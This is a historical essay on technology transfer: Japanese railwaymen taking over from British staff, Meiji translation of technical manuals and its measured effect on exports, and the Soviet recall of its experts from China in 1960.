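When Japan began building railways, the people who had to learn the work knew almost nothing about it. The government decided in December 1869 to build the first lines. It refused to confirm a concession, granted by the shogunate to Anton Portman of the American legation, that would have let Americans own the line between Tokyo and Yokohama. Harry Parkes, the British envoy who later blocked the cholera quarantine, supported the refusal and urged the Japanese to build and own their railways. Hayashi (1990), in *Traffic and Transport Technology*, points out that Japanese ownership suited Britain because it kept out American competitors, and Britain still expected to supply the money, engineers and equipment, which it did.

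Okuma Shigenobu and Ito, who handled the negotiations, made their first mistake when they commissioned an Englishman, Horatio Nelson Lay, to borrow a million pounds in London. Lay was to charge Japan 12 per cent interest, but he sold the bonds at 9 per cent and meant to keep the difference. The scheme became public when *The Times* published a notice of the loan. Okuma and Ito nearly lost the whole project, but they dismissed Lay and gave the business to a British bank. Okuma later admitted that "we did not fully understand the meaning of the word 'loan'".

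The officials' second mistake, if it was one, was choosing a narrow gauge (the distance between the rails), and they could not undo it. According to *Japan's discovery, import, and technical mastery of railways* (Harada, 1979), they had never heard the word "gauge" when Morel asked which one the railway should have. He explained the disputes over gauge in Britain and suggested 1,067 millimetres, which was in use in Ceylon and New Zealand, instead of the British standard of 1,435. The narrower track was cheaper to build, but it limited the size and speed of the trains. The army asked for the standard gauge in 1887, and the argument went on for another three decades. Each new kilometre of narrow track made the change more expensive, and the main network never switched.

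Hayashi is unsure why Japan chose the narrow gauge. Japan may have wanted to save money, or the British may simply have applied what they were using elsewhere in Asia. It may even have been the right choice for a poor and mountainous country, but the Japanese officials could not have known whether it was. They made one of the railway's most lasting decisions when they understood it least, and ten more years of training would not have helped them much once the rails were down.

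For a while they imported nearly everything, including ink, pencils and iron sleepers, the crosspieces that hold the rails. Morel advised them to use Japanese timber instead of iron sleepers, which did not suit the damp climate. He died of tuberculosis in the autumn of 1871, aged 30. His line between Tokyo's Shimbashi station and Yokohama opened on 14 October 1872.

In 1876 the railways employed 104 foreigners, nearly all of them British. They included the director and the chief engineer, but also train drivers, painters, blacksmiths, stonemasons, a timekeeper and the men who laid the track.

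### Construction and driving

Japanese staff took over these jobs at very different speeds:

| Work | Taken over by Japanese staff | Years after the 1872 opening |
|---|---|---|
| Directing construction of a line | 1878–80 | 6–8 |
| Driving trains | from April 1879 | 7 |
| Drawing up timetables | about 1890–95 | 18–23 |
| Deciding which locomotives to buy | late 1890s | about 25 |
| Making complete locomotives at home | 1912 | 40 |

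Construction came first because Japanese builders already had long experience of castle walls, river embankments and mine tunnels. In 1670, farmers near Mount Fuji had finished a tunnel to carry irrigation water from a mountain lake. Students of Western science had also learned European surveying before 1868. Harada (1993), in *Transportation in the Period of Railroad Priority (1892-1909)*, adds that workers from the shogunate's old building department did much of the earthwork, and were still organised as they had been twenty years earlier.

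These skills let the Japanese catch British mistakes. Inoue Masaru, who took charge of the railways in 1871, remembered that British masons smoothed every face of the stones for bridge walls, although only the upper and lower faces had to fit closely. He also remembered the British throwing away any sleeper that would not lie at an exact right angle to the rails. Under the original plan for Osaka station, trains would have had to back out. Inoue had it changed so that they could run straight through, which needed less track and made the trains easier to operate. To make these corrections, he needed some knowledge of engineering and the authority to overrule a foreigner, but he did not yet need to know how to build a whole railway.

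The line from Kobe to Osaka opened in May 1874 and reached Kyoto in February 1877. It passed under three rivers whose beds lay higher than the surrounding land. Workers closed off half of each river, dug down and built half of the tunnel, then diverted the water over the finished half and built the rest. British engineers planned and supervised this work, while their Japanese assistants surveyed under instruction, supervised labourers and gradually discovered which parts they could do alone.

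In May 1877 Inoue opened a training school at Osaka. It was smaller and much more practical than Dyer's college, and took promising men from among the railway's own workers. They could be useful quickly because they were already familiar with construction sites. *Meiji Modernizers* mentions that this hurt some officials, who owed their positions mainly to their ability to talk to the foreigners and were no longer needed once there were fewer foreigners.

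Inoue tested the school's graduates in 1878, when work began on the 18-kilometre line from Kyoto to Otsu, the first Japanese railway to cross mountains. Japanese engineers directed the construction, and Japanese contractors and labourers carried it out. Miners from the Ikuno silver mine dug the line's 665-metre Osakayama tunnel without machines, finishing it on 28 June 1880.

Accounts differ on how much help they had. Harada writes that the school's graduates worked without foreign advisers, but in his earlier study he says that British engineers planned some of the bridges. According to Hayashi, foreigners gave advice and designed both bridges and tunnels. Most likely, the Japanese ran the site, while foreigners designed at least the more difficult structures and remained available for questions. If so, the division was sensible, because an error in digging would show up within days and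 take some labour to fix, while an error in a bridge's design might go unnoticed until a train crossed it.

The number of foreign engineers on the government railways fell from more than 30 in 1874 to fewer than 10 in 1878. Nakamura (2023), in *The First Global Economy and the US-Japan Locomotive Trade*, attributes this to the rapid training of Japanese civil engineers and to a shortage of money. The government did not want more foreign investment because it feared foreign control, and the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877 had emptied the treasury and caused inflation. The shortage had stopped new construction between the Kyoto line and the start of the Otsu line. Some of the engineers therefore left because Japan could replace them and others because it had nothing for them to build, but the figures alone don't show how many left for each reason.

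The Japanese learned to drive trains by a simpler method. From the beginning, each British driver had a Japanese fireman, who shovelled the coal and kept up the steam. Over several years the fireman gained tacit knowledge, such as how hard the engine could pull on each slope and how early to brake for each station. The driver stood next to him and could correct him if he misjudged the fire. In April 1879 a Japanese driver took a train from Shimbashi to Yokohama for the first time, and the railway then moved quickly to use Japanese drivers everywhere.

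The railway could take seven years to train Japanese drivers because British drivers were still there to do the job. It could wait until it trusted a man before letting him drive alone.

### Timetables and purchasing

By the end of the 1870s the railways had released almost all of the hundred or so foreigners they had once employed. Those who stayed mostly maintained engines and carriages, designed bridges and tunnels, or advised on general operations. Japanese crews could run the trains by then, but a British employee still scheduled them, so Harada goes too far in concluding that independence in operating the railway was almost total.

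Most of the network was single track, so trains going opposite ways could pass each other only at stations. To plan where they would pass, the British staff drew a graph with time along the bottom and distance up the side. Each train was a sloping line, steeper if the train went faster. Two trains would meet where their lines crossed, so the planner moved the lines until every crossing fell at a station. The Japanese staff saw only the finished timetable. They could follow it but could not work out how it was made, so they could not safely make another.

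Japanese railwaymen liked to tell a story that Walter Page, the British traffic manager, kept his method of drawing timetables as graphs secret and always locked his office. One day he forgot, and a Japanese colleague found the graphs in his desk. Harada does not vouch for the story, and it fits badly with the generosity of most foreign employees. But it would help explain why the Japanese staff seem to have started drawing such graphs only in the early or middle 1890s, when Page had supervised the timetables since 1874. The exact date is uncertain because the oldest surviving graph is from the second half of that decade.

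If the method really was a secret, it was a simple one that anybody who had seen a graph could have understood in an afternoon. Tacit knowledge takes years to pass on even when the teacher is willing, but codified knowledge can be just as hard to get if nobody shows it to you. An employer who sees only the results might not know what to ask for.

British managers continued to choose the locomotives for even longer. They wrote the specifications and did the buying, and Nakamura finds that 99 per cent of Japan's locomotives in 1887 were British. He links this share to the managers' role and is probably right, though Britain was also the world's leading exporter of locomotives and had lent Japan the money for its first line. The managers need not have been dishonest, since an engineer trained in Britain would naturally specify the kind of engine he knew.

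Private railways were the first to break the habit, because they received little technical help from the government line and had to find their own engineers and equipment. The Kyushu Railway hired a German consultant, Hermann Rumschöttel, in 1888 and bought everything from Germany, so its purchases still followed a foreign adviser's preferences. The Sanyo Railway used its own Japanese engineers, with Iwasaki as the central figure, and began buying American locomotives in the early 1890s. Companies also invited competing bids. American makers could deliver faster and more cheaply than British firms because they used standard, interchangeable parts, while the British relied on skilled handwork.

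In 1894 and 1895 Francis Trevithick, a British engineer on the government railways, tested British and American locomotives against each other. The British engines used less fuel, but the American engines were faster and pulled more. Japanese railways could now choose an engine to suit the job. British makers lost a good deal of business because of the tests, so Trevithick was evidently willing to report results that did not favour his own country.

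The government railways dismissed the British directors, chief engineers and locomotive superintendents in the late 1890s and gave their decisions to Japanese managers. Four of the six most senior engineers and officials, including the director, had studied in the United States. In 1897 Japan bought more new locomotives from America than from Britain. Baldwin, the largest American maker, built 501 engines that year, and 115 of them went to Japan. The Japanese managers may have had preferences of their own, but they could now compare suppliers without relying on a British superintendent to judge British engines.

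### Building locomotives

Making a locomotive was much harder than buying or driving one. From 1875 the railway's workshop at Kobe built wooden carriage bodies and put them on imported wheels and frames. The workshops at Kobe and Shimbashi also repaired engines, so their mechanics learned how the parts fitted together and which wore out.

In October 1892 the Kobe works began building its first locomotive under its superintendent, Richard Trevithick, Francis's brother. The locomotive was ready in May 1893. The workshop cast the cylinders and axle boxes, but the frame plates and steel tubes were British because Japan had no modern steelworks. Trevithick was proud that Japanese engineers and workers had made the castings with only one foreign foreman present. He and the foreman could check the design and workmanship before anyone raised steam in the boiler, when a serious error could have killed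 people.

The locomotive built in Japan in 1893 still relied on a foreign design and much foreign material. Hayashi calls it a piece of handicraft. Skilled men had fitted its parts individually, so only the workshop that made it could properly repair it. A country could build a few engines this way and still be unable to supply a railway. Japan's private companies were buying American locomotives by the dozen in these years.

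Civil engineers were closer to designing on their own by then. In 1893 the railway opened a line over the Usui Pass, north-west of Tokyo, that was so steep the trains had to grip a toothed rail. A British engineer guided the project, but the Japanese designed and built the 26 tunnels and the bridges themselves.

Japan learned to design locomotives partly by copying. In 1910 the national railway ordered 12 from Germany, 26 from the United States and 12 from Britain, all to the same basic specification. The makers interpreted it differently, and the British engines, for example, came without a superheater, a device that heats the steam further so that it does more work. When the engines arrived, Japanese engineers and manufacturers took them apart, measured and tested every component, and built exact copies from the same materials. The next year they enlarged the boiler and the water tank.

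That last step was the important one because it took more than the accurate measurements, good steel and careful workers needed to copy an engine. To change the size of the boiler, an engineer must also know how this will affect the weight on each axle and whether the track can bear it. Having several designs for the same specification presumably helped, because engineers could compare them to see which features were necessary and which were only one maker's habit.

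Harada dates fully domestic production to 1912, forty years after the first line opened. Nakamura (2025), in *Trading Locomotives*, similarly places the mass production of large locomotives just before the First World War and credits engineers educated in Japan. Tariffs also helped. Japan raised the duty on machinery as soon as it could set its own tariffs, in 1911, and imported few steam locomotives after that.

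Hayashi dates real self-reliance to between 1910 and 1920, which seems more accurate than 1893. In 1919 the Hamamatsu works completed the first C51, an express locomotive that Japanese engineers had designed for Japanese conditions. It ran on narrow track at speeds that other railways normally reached only on wider track. So the railways took between seven and about twenty years to become independent in operation, depending on whether that includes writing timetables, and more than forty to become independent in design.

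The railway came to depend on foreign technology again when it began to electrify its lines and had to import electric locomotives from several countries. These broke down often in Japanese conditions and had few parts in common. In 1928, after another round of importing and learning, Japan produced a main-line electric locomotive of its own.

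## Translating Western technical knowledge into Japanese

Dyer's college taught in English, which worked for a few hundred engineers, but spinning mill owners, foremen and schoolteachers had no time to learn a foreign language. As long as technical knowledge was available only in European languages, they needed a foreigner, or a Japanese person who had studied with foreigners, to explain it. With books in Japanese, they could keep learning after the foreign teachers had gone home.

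### Finding the words

Japan's first cotton spinning mill shows how hard it was to work without such books. In the 1850s Shimazu Nariakira, lord of the Satsuma domain, showed an English book to his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu. Ishikawa could not read English, but he could read Dutch, the language of the only Westerners the shoguns had allowed to trade in Japan. He sent the book to Nagasaki to be translated into Dutch, which took a year, and only then learned that it was about cotton spinning. The mill opened at Kagoshima in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu hired Ishikawa. Juhász and colleagues blame the language barrier for the delay, though the translation took only one of the eleven years.

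The shogunate had employed translators since 1811, when it opened an office for Western books within its astronomical bureau. The linguist John Whitman, commenting on Language Log's *The transformative power of translation*, notes that this office became a separate institute in 1856 and began to teach as well as translate. Officials called it the Institute of Barbarian Books. Meade (2017) writes that by then many scholars thought Dutch books were becoming an obsolete way to learn Western science and wanted English and French ones.

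The institute's translators had no Japanese words for a railway or a steam engine. They needed to invent them, because a page full of English words spelled out by sound would have meant nothing to a reader who knew no English. They also had to agree on the new words, since a reader who had learned one translator's word for "boiler" would not recognise a different one in the next book.

They solved the first problem with Chinese characters, which every educated Japanese person could read. In 1866 the translator Fukuzawa Yukichi needed a word for "telegraph". French and German readers can recognize the English word because *télégraphe* and *Telegraf* come from the same Greek roots, "far" and "write". Fukuzawa joined *den*, the character for electricity, to *shin*, the character for a message, and got *denshin*. A reader might not guess what an "electric message" was, but would easily remember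 it after one explanation. The characters could also be reused in new words. The telephone later became *denwa*, "electric talk", so anyone who knew *denshin* already knew half of the word.

Dictionaries dealt with the second problem by giving translators a shared list of words. The institute published a pocket English-Japanese dictionary in 1862, but printed only 200 copies. A reprint in 1866 reached far more people. The 1871 dictionary had two to three times as many words, including many technical terms.

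New terms sometimes met with objections. While translating an economics book, Fukuzawa coined *kyoso* for "competition" from characters meaning "compete" and "contend". His Confucian patron disliked it and suggested phrases about merchants' generosity and love of the nation instead. Fukuzawa kept *kyoso*, which is still the usual Japanese word for competition.

Juhász and colleagues measured how fast the vocabulary grew using a historical dictionary of 300,000 Japanese words that records when each first appeared in writing. They found about 100 new words a year before the 1860s, around 500 after the first dictionaries and more than 1,000 after the dictionary of 1871. Perry's men had shown the Japanese a working model railway and a telegraph in 1854, but the number of new words per year hardly changed for years afterwards.

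Whitman notes, however, that an earlier version of the same graph shows nearly 500 new words in 1837, and no later year matched that total until 1868. One book full of new terms could cause such a jump, so the yearly figures are a rough guide at best. Peter Kornicki, a historian of Japanese books, adds in another comment that scholars had been building a scientific vocabulary since the eighteenth century, mainly for medicine and botany. The dictionaries of the 1860s and 1870s therefore extended an old practice to engineering and industry.

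China benefited too, because Chinese students in Japan took thousands of these words home. Few Chinese readers now realise that Japanese translators gave the Chinese words for "physics" and "economics" their modern meanings. When China began translating Russian manuals in the 1950s, it already had much of the vocabulary it needed.

### Books and readers

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein measured how much a person could learn about industry in each of 33 languages, including the 20 with the most speakers. They collected the catalogues of national or other major libraries and counted the books on applied science, technology, industry, commerce and agriculture, leaving out medicine and pure science. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

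In 1870, Japanese had no more technical books than most other languages. The number had grown by 1.6 per cent a year since 1600, doubling every 44 years. Between 1870 and 1900 it grew by 8.8 per cent a year, doubling every eight years. The National Diet Library in Tokyo holds 706 technical books published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

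These counts depend on what libraries kept. The researchers found no usable national catalogue for Arabic or Russian, so they relied on WorldCat, an international catalogue that probably misses more than a national catalogue would. Some of Japan's lead over other poor countries may therefore come from its good libraries, though hardly all of it.

The number of translations grew even faster than the number of other technical books. Japanese translators had translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but 608 by 1900. Even so, the catalogues list most of the technical books in Japanese as original works. Some were probably loose adaptations of foreign books, but others must have been written by Japanese authors who now knew enough to explain the subject themselves.

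Some translations appeared soon after the originals. The American instructions for a family knitting machine came out in 1871 and were available in Japanese by 1873. Other translations had to be redone. A land surveying manual was translated into Japanese in 1873 and again in 1886, when Japanese teachers were replacing foreigners in technical schools and needed textbooks.

Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the translators of technical books they could identify from 1870 to 1885 were government employees. They consider this a minimum, since biographical dictionaries do not list every job a person held. They argue that private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase one and sell it as his own.

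The state certainly employed most of the people who could translate technical books, but their salaries do not prove that it commissioned the translations. A ministry clerk who translated a dyeing manual in the evenings and sold it himself would count towards the 74 per cent. Meade, who studied the translators of more than fifty works on technology from the 1870s, finds that the government often led the effort, but that many translators used cheap printing and an open book market to publish their own work.

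Technical books also needed readers. The government made elementary school compulsory in 1872, but many parents refused to send their children. The Ministry of Education admitted in 1877 that people did not yet find schooling useful. Enrolment still rose, from 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls in 1874 to 58 and 23 per cent in 1879. The ministry's statistics show about 65 and 31 per cent in 1890. Juhász and colleagues give 91 and 72 per cent for that year, but the ministry does not report rates that high until 1900, so they appear to have misdated the figures.

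The curriculum suited an industrial country, since at least 40 per cent of class time over eight years of elementary school was supposed to go to scientific subjects. Army examiners in 1909 found that in all but one prefecture, more than 90 per cent of conscripts could write a formal letter, and they expected men with six years of schooling to solve word problems that needed algebra. But those conscripts had been at school in the 1890s. In the 1880s many workers could not have read a technical manual, though a foreman or mill manager often could.

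The Japanese government paid for translation, teaching and foreign experts mainly through a new land tax introduced in 1873. In 1880 it spent 11 per cent of its budget on education. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China, so the Chinese government could not have paid for the same plan.

### Measuring which industries gained

Manufactures made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend. Their share then rose to about 60 per cent by 1896 and stayed near that level for decades. Juhász and colleagues suspected that it rose because Japanese businessmen could now read in Japanese how to make things. If so, the industries in which there was most to learn from Western books should have grown fastest.

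To measure how much there was to learn, they took the summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852 as a record of the new technology of the Industrial Revolution. For the industries in their trade data they chose 460 English manuals, or parts of them, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century. They then compared the vocabulary of each industry's manuals with that of the patents. A computer turned the texts into lists of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase. A term got a high number if a text used it often, and a lower one if nearly every text used it. If P is the list for the patents and M the list for an industry's manuals, the industry's British patent relevance is

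(P · M) / (‖P‖ × ‖M‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two numbers for each term and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, so that a long manual does not score higher just because it is long. If only "engine" and "spindle" counted, with values of 3 and 4 in the patents and 4 and 3 in the manuals, the score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Manuals that shared no terms with the patents would score 0. In the real data, textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while lead scored 0.007.

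The measure does not depend on what the Japanese chose to translate. If it did, the books could seem to have caused growth that was coming anyway, because translators might have picked industries that were already doing well.

Between the early 1880s and about 1910, Japanese exports grew faster in industries with higher relevance. For each additional standard deviation of relevance, roughly an industry's typical distance from the average, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster on average. Productivity, inferred from trade patterns, grew 1.2 points faster. The export result held when the researchers left out textiles or exports to the rest of Asia, and when they used American patents instead of British ones.

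The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, before Japan had many technical books, exports from high-relevance industries grew more slowly than exports from other industries. The relationship between relevance and export growth turned positive around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade.

The 12-point figure is hard to take literally, though the direction of the effect is more believable. An industry that grew by 12 per cent a year would be 17 times as large after 25 years. When growth is measured from 1875 instead, the paper's estimates for the years after 1890 are at most about 3 points a year. The 12-point figure may be so high partly because the main calculation treats industries that stopped exporting altogether as shrinking by 100 per cent a year. The median Japanese industry in that sample grew by 4 per cent a year but the average was minus 5 per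 cent, so some industries must have shrunk very fast.

### Did the books cause the growth?

A comparison with 36 other countries and colonies makes it unlikely that a worldwide boom in demand for cloth, rather than technical books, explains Japan's success. Such a boom would have helped textile exporters everywhere, but outside Japan, industries grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly for each standard deviation increase in relevance.

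Countries that spoke English, French, German or Italian should have looked more like Japan, since their people had plenty to read. The relationship was 7.8 points higher in these countries than in the remaining ones, but it was minus 7.0 points in the remaining ones, so the net effect in the countries with many books was only 0.8 points, which is close to zero. Juhász and colleagues describe the European pattern as similar to Japan's but smaller, which overstates the similarity. They suggest that Japan gained more because it had more to learn. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves Japan as the only strong case.

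The trade figures for other countries are incomplete as well. They come from the records of Japan, the United States, Belgium and Italy, so other countries' exports appear only if one of those four bought them. The yarn that Bombay's mills sold to China, for example, is missing. India still gives the argument some support. Its colleges taught engineering in English, but the 1891 census counted only 386,032 Indians who could read English, about 0.14 per cent of the population. India started building cotton mills before Japan did, but Japan later outcompeted it.

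The timing is evidence against explanations that rely on something Japan had long had, such as the fairly high literacy of the shogunate's last decades. It is much weaker evidence against explanations that rely on other changes in the 1880s. Japan founded a central bank in 1882, and private companies multiplied later in the decade. Juhász and colleagues cite research showing that investors in Japanese government debt hardly reacted to the new bank, but government bond prices are weak evidence of whether a mill could get a loan.

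The most serious rival explanation is the training of engineers. Like the translated books, the new graduates arrived in the 1880s and were most useful in industries that used Western machinery. They had learned from English manuals, so a spinning mill could have gained from British technology by hiring a graduate, even if nobody there had read about it in Japanese. In 1893 and 1898, cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive and more profitable than those without. Successful mills may simply have been better able to hire engineers, but the evidence gives no reason to credit the books alone.

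One way to separate the two would be to compare industries with equal patent relevance whose manuals reached Japanese readers at different times. If books mattered by themselves, the industry with the earlier manual should have grown first. Juhász and colleagues could not run this test because they deliberately avoided using translation dates, fearing that translators had favoured promising industries. Industrial growth might also partly explain the increase in technical books, since a growing industry creates customers for them. Book numbers and manufactured exports rose together in the 1880s.

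The study also reveals little about tacit knowledge, because its measure covers only what inventors and engineers had written down. Yet Japan was paying for written and tacit knowledge at the same time. *Accessing Technical Education in Modern Japan* (2022) lists lectures, practical training and internships alongside print as ways technical knowledge reached the country. Large spinning mills ran schools for their male workers, with textbooks taken mainly from the translated catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, a British machine maker. The men read about a machine and then worked on it. Export figures can't show how well they would have done with only the books or only the machines.

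China later went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translated from Russian, but its income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues attribute this to Mao's economic policies and conclude that technical books are necessary for development but not sufficient. China's experience shows that they are not sufficient, but it is harder to establish from Japan's success alone that they are necessary.

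### Why it helped that the technology was old

Japan was learning technology that other countries had long used. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) finds an average of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. The lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles and 51 for the telegraph, but only two for 4G mobile networks. Poverty and war also delay adoption, so these lags don't measure how long people need to learn a technology. But they do show that a country could start decades late in the nineteenth century and still be learning something that much of the world had yet to adopt.

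Old technology is easier to learn from books than new technology. In 1790, a good deal of what a British spinner knew was either manual skill or a trade secret. By 1850, engineers had settled on designs that worked, and manuals described them. Japanese mill owners could buy machines that others had already improved, without spending money on designs that failed. British patents from 1780 to 1852 explain about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth among Japanese industries, compared with 8 per cent for those from 1853 to 1879. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that Japan gained most from the older technology.

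Stability also gives the learner time. The book that Ishikawa sent to Nagasaki was still useful when it came back a year later, and a translator could spend several years on a manual without it becoming obsolete before it was printed.

How quickly a learner catches up depends on how much faster it translates knowledge than the leader produces it. If the leading country has 1,000 useful manuals and adds 20 a year, a learner that starts with none and translates 100 a year will have them all after twelve and a half years. If the leader adds 100 a year instead, the learner will always be 1,000 manuals behind, however good the translations are. People trying to learn from an AI that kept improving could be in the same position, even if its knowledge could be put in terms humans understand.

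## The Soviet withdrawal of July 1960

In July 1960 the Soviet Union ordered home its experts working in Chinese factories and ministries. Much of what China was learning in the 1950s still depended on these experts, whom their government could recall, whereas nobody could take back the manuals Japan had translated.

### Who chose the experts, and whom they obeyed

Meiji ministries signed a contract with each foreigner they hired, whereas China asked the Soviet government for experts and Soviet organisations selected them. *Foreign experts in the People's Republic of China* (Zhang Jing, 2021) describes three ways they came. An agreement of 27 March 1950 covered government advisers, designers, factory tutors, professors and doctors. They worked under a Soviet general adviser, and China's Foreign Ministry formally employed them. Under separate agreements on technical assistance, the Soviet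 trade mission organised groups of experts and China's Ministry of Foreign Trade employed them. Others came briefly for a single task, such as fighting an epidemic or a plague of insects, or surveying forests from the air.

Chinese officials decided how many experts to request. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, applied to the Foreign Experts Bureau, and the State Council, China's cabinet, had to approve. Li Zhang's *Soviet experts in Chinese Academy of Sciences* reports that the academy asked for eight advisers in 1953, but the plan of August 1954 allowed it only three. In 1955 it wanted seven, and a deputy prime minister agreed, but the Soviet deputy chief adviser thought China should make better use of the experts it already had, and the academy settled for four.

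China paid at least some of the experts' living costs. Stozhenko, a Soviet geography professor, complained to a friend that advisers were overeating, sleeping in luxury rooms and travelling in style at China's expense.

But the experts took their orders from Moscow, which told them not to comment on Chinese politics, and Soviet secrecy rules limited what they could teach. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union treated semiconductors and computers as confidential and titanium alloys as top secret. It delayed, cut or refused the academy's requests for experts in such fields, and some who came were not allowed to share what they knew.

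Soviet experts and their Chinese counterparts usually worked in the same plant or institute. In factories, the experts served as technical tutors. At the academy, most joined a research institute or an expedition, and after 1957 they spent less time directing Chinese scientists and more time doing research with them. A few senior advisers had much wider influence. The soil scientist Viktor Kovda arrived in October 1954 as adviser to the academy's president, and three months later he proposed a national research plan, which led to China's first long-term science plan in 1956. He left in June 1955, the day after his wife died in Moscow, and the academy had no chief adviser until his successor arrived in December.

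### Two offers to take them home

In 1957 Mao told the French politician Edgar Faure that China would be helpless without Soviet experts and machines, but that the experts would leave once their work was done. Spengler (1975), in *Der Abzug der sowjetischen Berater und die Neuorientierung der Wissenschaftspolitik*, quotes the remark and points out that the experts left before finishing their work. They could have left even sooner, because Moscow had previously offered to withdraw them.

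Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, discussed foreign advisers with the Soviet ambassador on 30 October 1956, during the uprising in Hungary. According to the ambassador's record (Yudin, 1956, *Diary of Soviet Ambassador P.F. Yudin, Memorandum of Conversation with Liu Shaoqi*), Liu said that advisers often knew too little about the country they worked in, and that local officials blamed their own mistakes on them. China had brought its advisers home from Vietnam, except for technical specialists. Liu suggested that the Soviet Union consider doing the same elsewhere, but by agreement rather than suddenly, as it had in Yugoslavia. He expected some countries to insist on keeping their advisers because they had grown used to them, and he thought Moscow should persist.

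Liu had given sensible advice about other countries but was not ready to apply it to China. When Yudin later asked him about the Soviet specialists in China's central government, Liu declined to answer and said the question needed careful study.

Around the end of 1956 Moscow offered to recall its experts from all the socialist countries, saying that those countries now had enough trained people of their own. Most accepted, but China asked to keep a large group. This account comes from the Soviet embassy's note of July 1960, translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960). Khrushchev gave East Germany's ruling party the same account in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (1960). In 1960 Moscow had an obvious interest in showing that it had never forced its experts on anyone,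 but Yudin's diary makes the account more believable because he wrote it at the time of the offer and had already raised the subject with Zhou Enlai, the prime minister.

China still wanted more help in 1958. *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) puts the number of Soviet specialists in the country at 2,419. In May Zhou asked for help with 48 more projects, worth almost 400 million roubles.

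Mao objected when Moscow wanted a share of control in return. In April the Soviet defence minister proposed that the two countries build a radio station to communicate with submarines in the Pacific, with the Soviet Union paying 70 per cent of the cost. Chinese leaders wanted the station and the technical help, but they insisted on paying for it themselves so that China alone would own it. On 21 July Yudin went further and proposed a joint fleet. Mao was furious and asked whether China would be in charge, with the Soviet Union helping, or whether Moscow would help only if it shared the management. He also criticised the work of Soviet specialists in China, and the next day he lectured Yudin for five more hours.

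Khrushchev went to Beijing soon afterwards, and Chinese leaders complained to the Soviet visitors about some of the experts. The Soviets again offered to withdraw the experts, but China again asked for them to stay. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970* records that the two governments signed the agreement for another 47 plants on 8 August.

Mao's refusal of a joint fleet with the Soviet Union was consistent with his wish for Soviet experts. He wanted roughly what the Meiji government had, foreigners who would teach and design without sharing control. But China could not stop Moscow from recalling the experts.

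### How the quarrel reached the factories

In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply China's output within a few years by mobilising the whole population. The party promised to overtake Britain in major industrial products in 15 years or less. It merged farms into huge communes and had people smelt iron in backyard furnaces.

The campaign left less room for cautious technical advice. Khrushchev complained that when Soviet experts tried to correct mistakes in production, Chinese staff loudly declared their advice outdated and conservative. Soviet complaints from July 1960 should be discounted somewhat, but other accounts are similar. Spengler cites the memoir of a Soviet chemist who taught in Kunming, in the south-west. His students wanted to learn only how to analyse iron ore, which was abundant in the province. Others rejected the official organic chemistry textbook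 as unrealistic and wrote their own. The chemist was rather condescending about this, but his account fits what other former advisers recalled in *Soviet and Chinese Comrades Look Back at the Friendship Decade*.

Relations between the leaders got worse at the same time. Khrushchev wanted peaceful coexistence with the United States, which Mao considered a retreat from revolution. In June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a model atomic bomb. In September Moscow stayed neutral in a border clash between China and India. *Cuba and SinoIndian conflict* describes Chinese leaders' anger that a socialist state had not supported them against a "bourgeois" one. The dispute became open at a meeting of communist parties in Bucharest in June 1960.

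By then Chinese officials were trying to win over the experts. On 19 May the office director of an electrical research institute in Guangzhou invited its Soviet experts to discuss *Long Live Leninism*, an anthology in Russian that set out the Chinese position. Officials elsewhere made experts accept copies. Two senior Chinese officers used a meeting with Soviet military experts to argue about war and peace. Even discussing such a book openly was risky for the experts, because their careers depended on Moscow.

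### Two accounts of the withdrawal

Chinese sources date the Soviet note to 16 July, but the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates it to 18 July. The archive's copy is undated and comes from the East German party's files. Khrushchev sent the East Germans a copy with his letter of 18 July, so the archive's date may be that of the letter.

In the note, the embassy blamed China. It complained of the political pressure and said that Chinese staff had ignored the experts' recommendations and even made a show of burning documents the experts had prepared. Some experts believed that the Chinese were spying on them. The embassy announced that all the experts, including military advisers, would go home "in accordance with their own wishes".

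That last claim is doubtful. Khrushchev told the East Germans only that many of the specialists had asked to leave. Li Zhang found that most of the experts who left the academy last had arrived between March and June 1960, and that few of them had finished their work. It is hard to believe that they all independently decided to leave.

The fullest Chinese reply is a party letter of 29 February 1964, published in Foreign Languages Press' *Seven Letters Exchanged Between the Central Committees* (1964). The Chinese leaders wrote that they had asked Moscow to reconsider, but that within a month it had withdrawn 1,390 experts, torn up 343 contracts and supplementary contracts, and scrapped 257 joint projects. The experts had been working at more than 250 enterprises and institutions. Their departure, the leaders wrote, had interrupted important design and research work, suspended construction,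 and delayed production at new factories and mines. They accused Moscow of taking advantage of natural disasters in China to pressure its government.

Chinese officials insisted that China had always respected and trusted the experts, but they did not respond to the complaints about *Long Live Leninism* or mention that China had twice turned down a withdrawal. The Soviet embassy had ignored the withdrawal's effect on unfinished plants. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible. Chinese officials probably made many experts' work unpleasant, and Moscow broke its agreements without giving China time to adjust.

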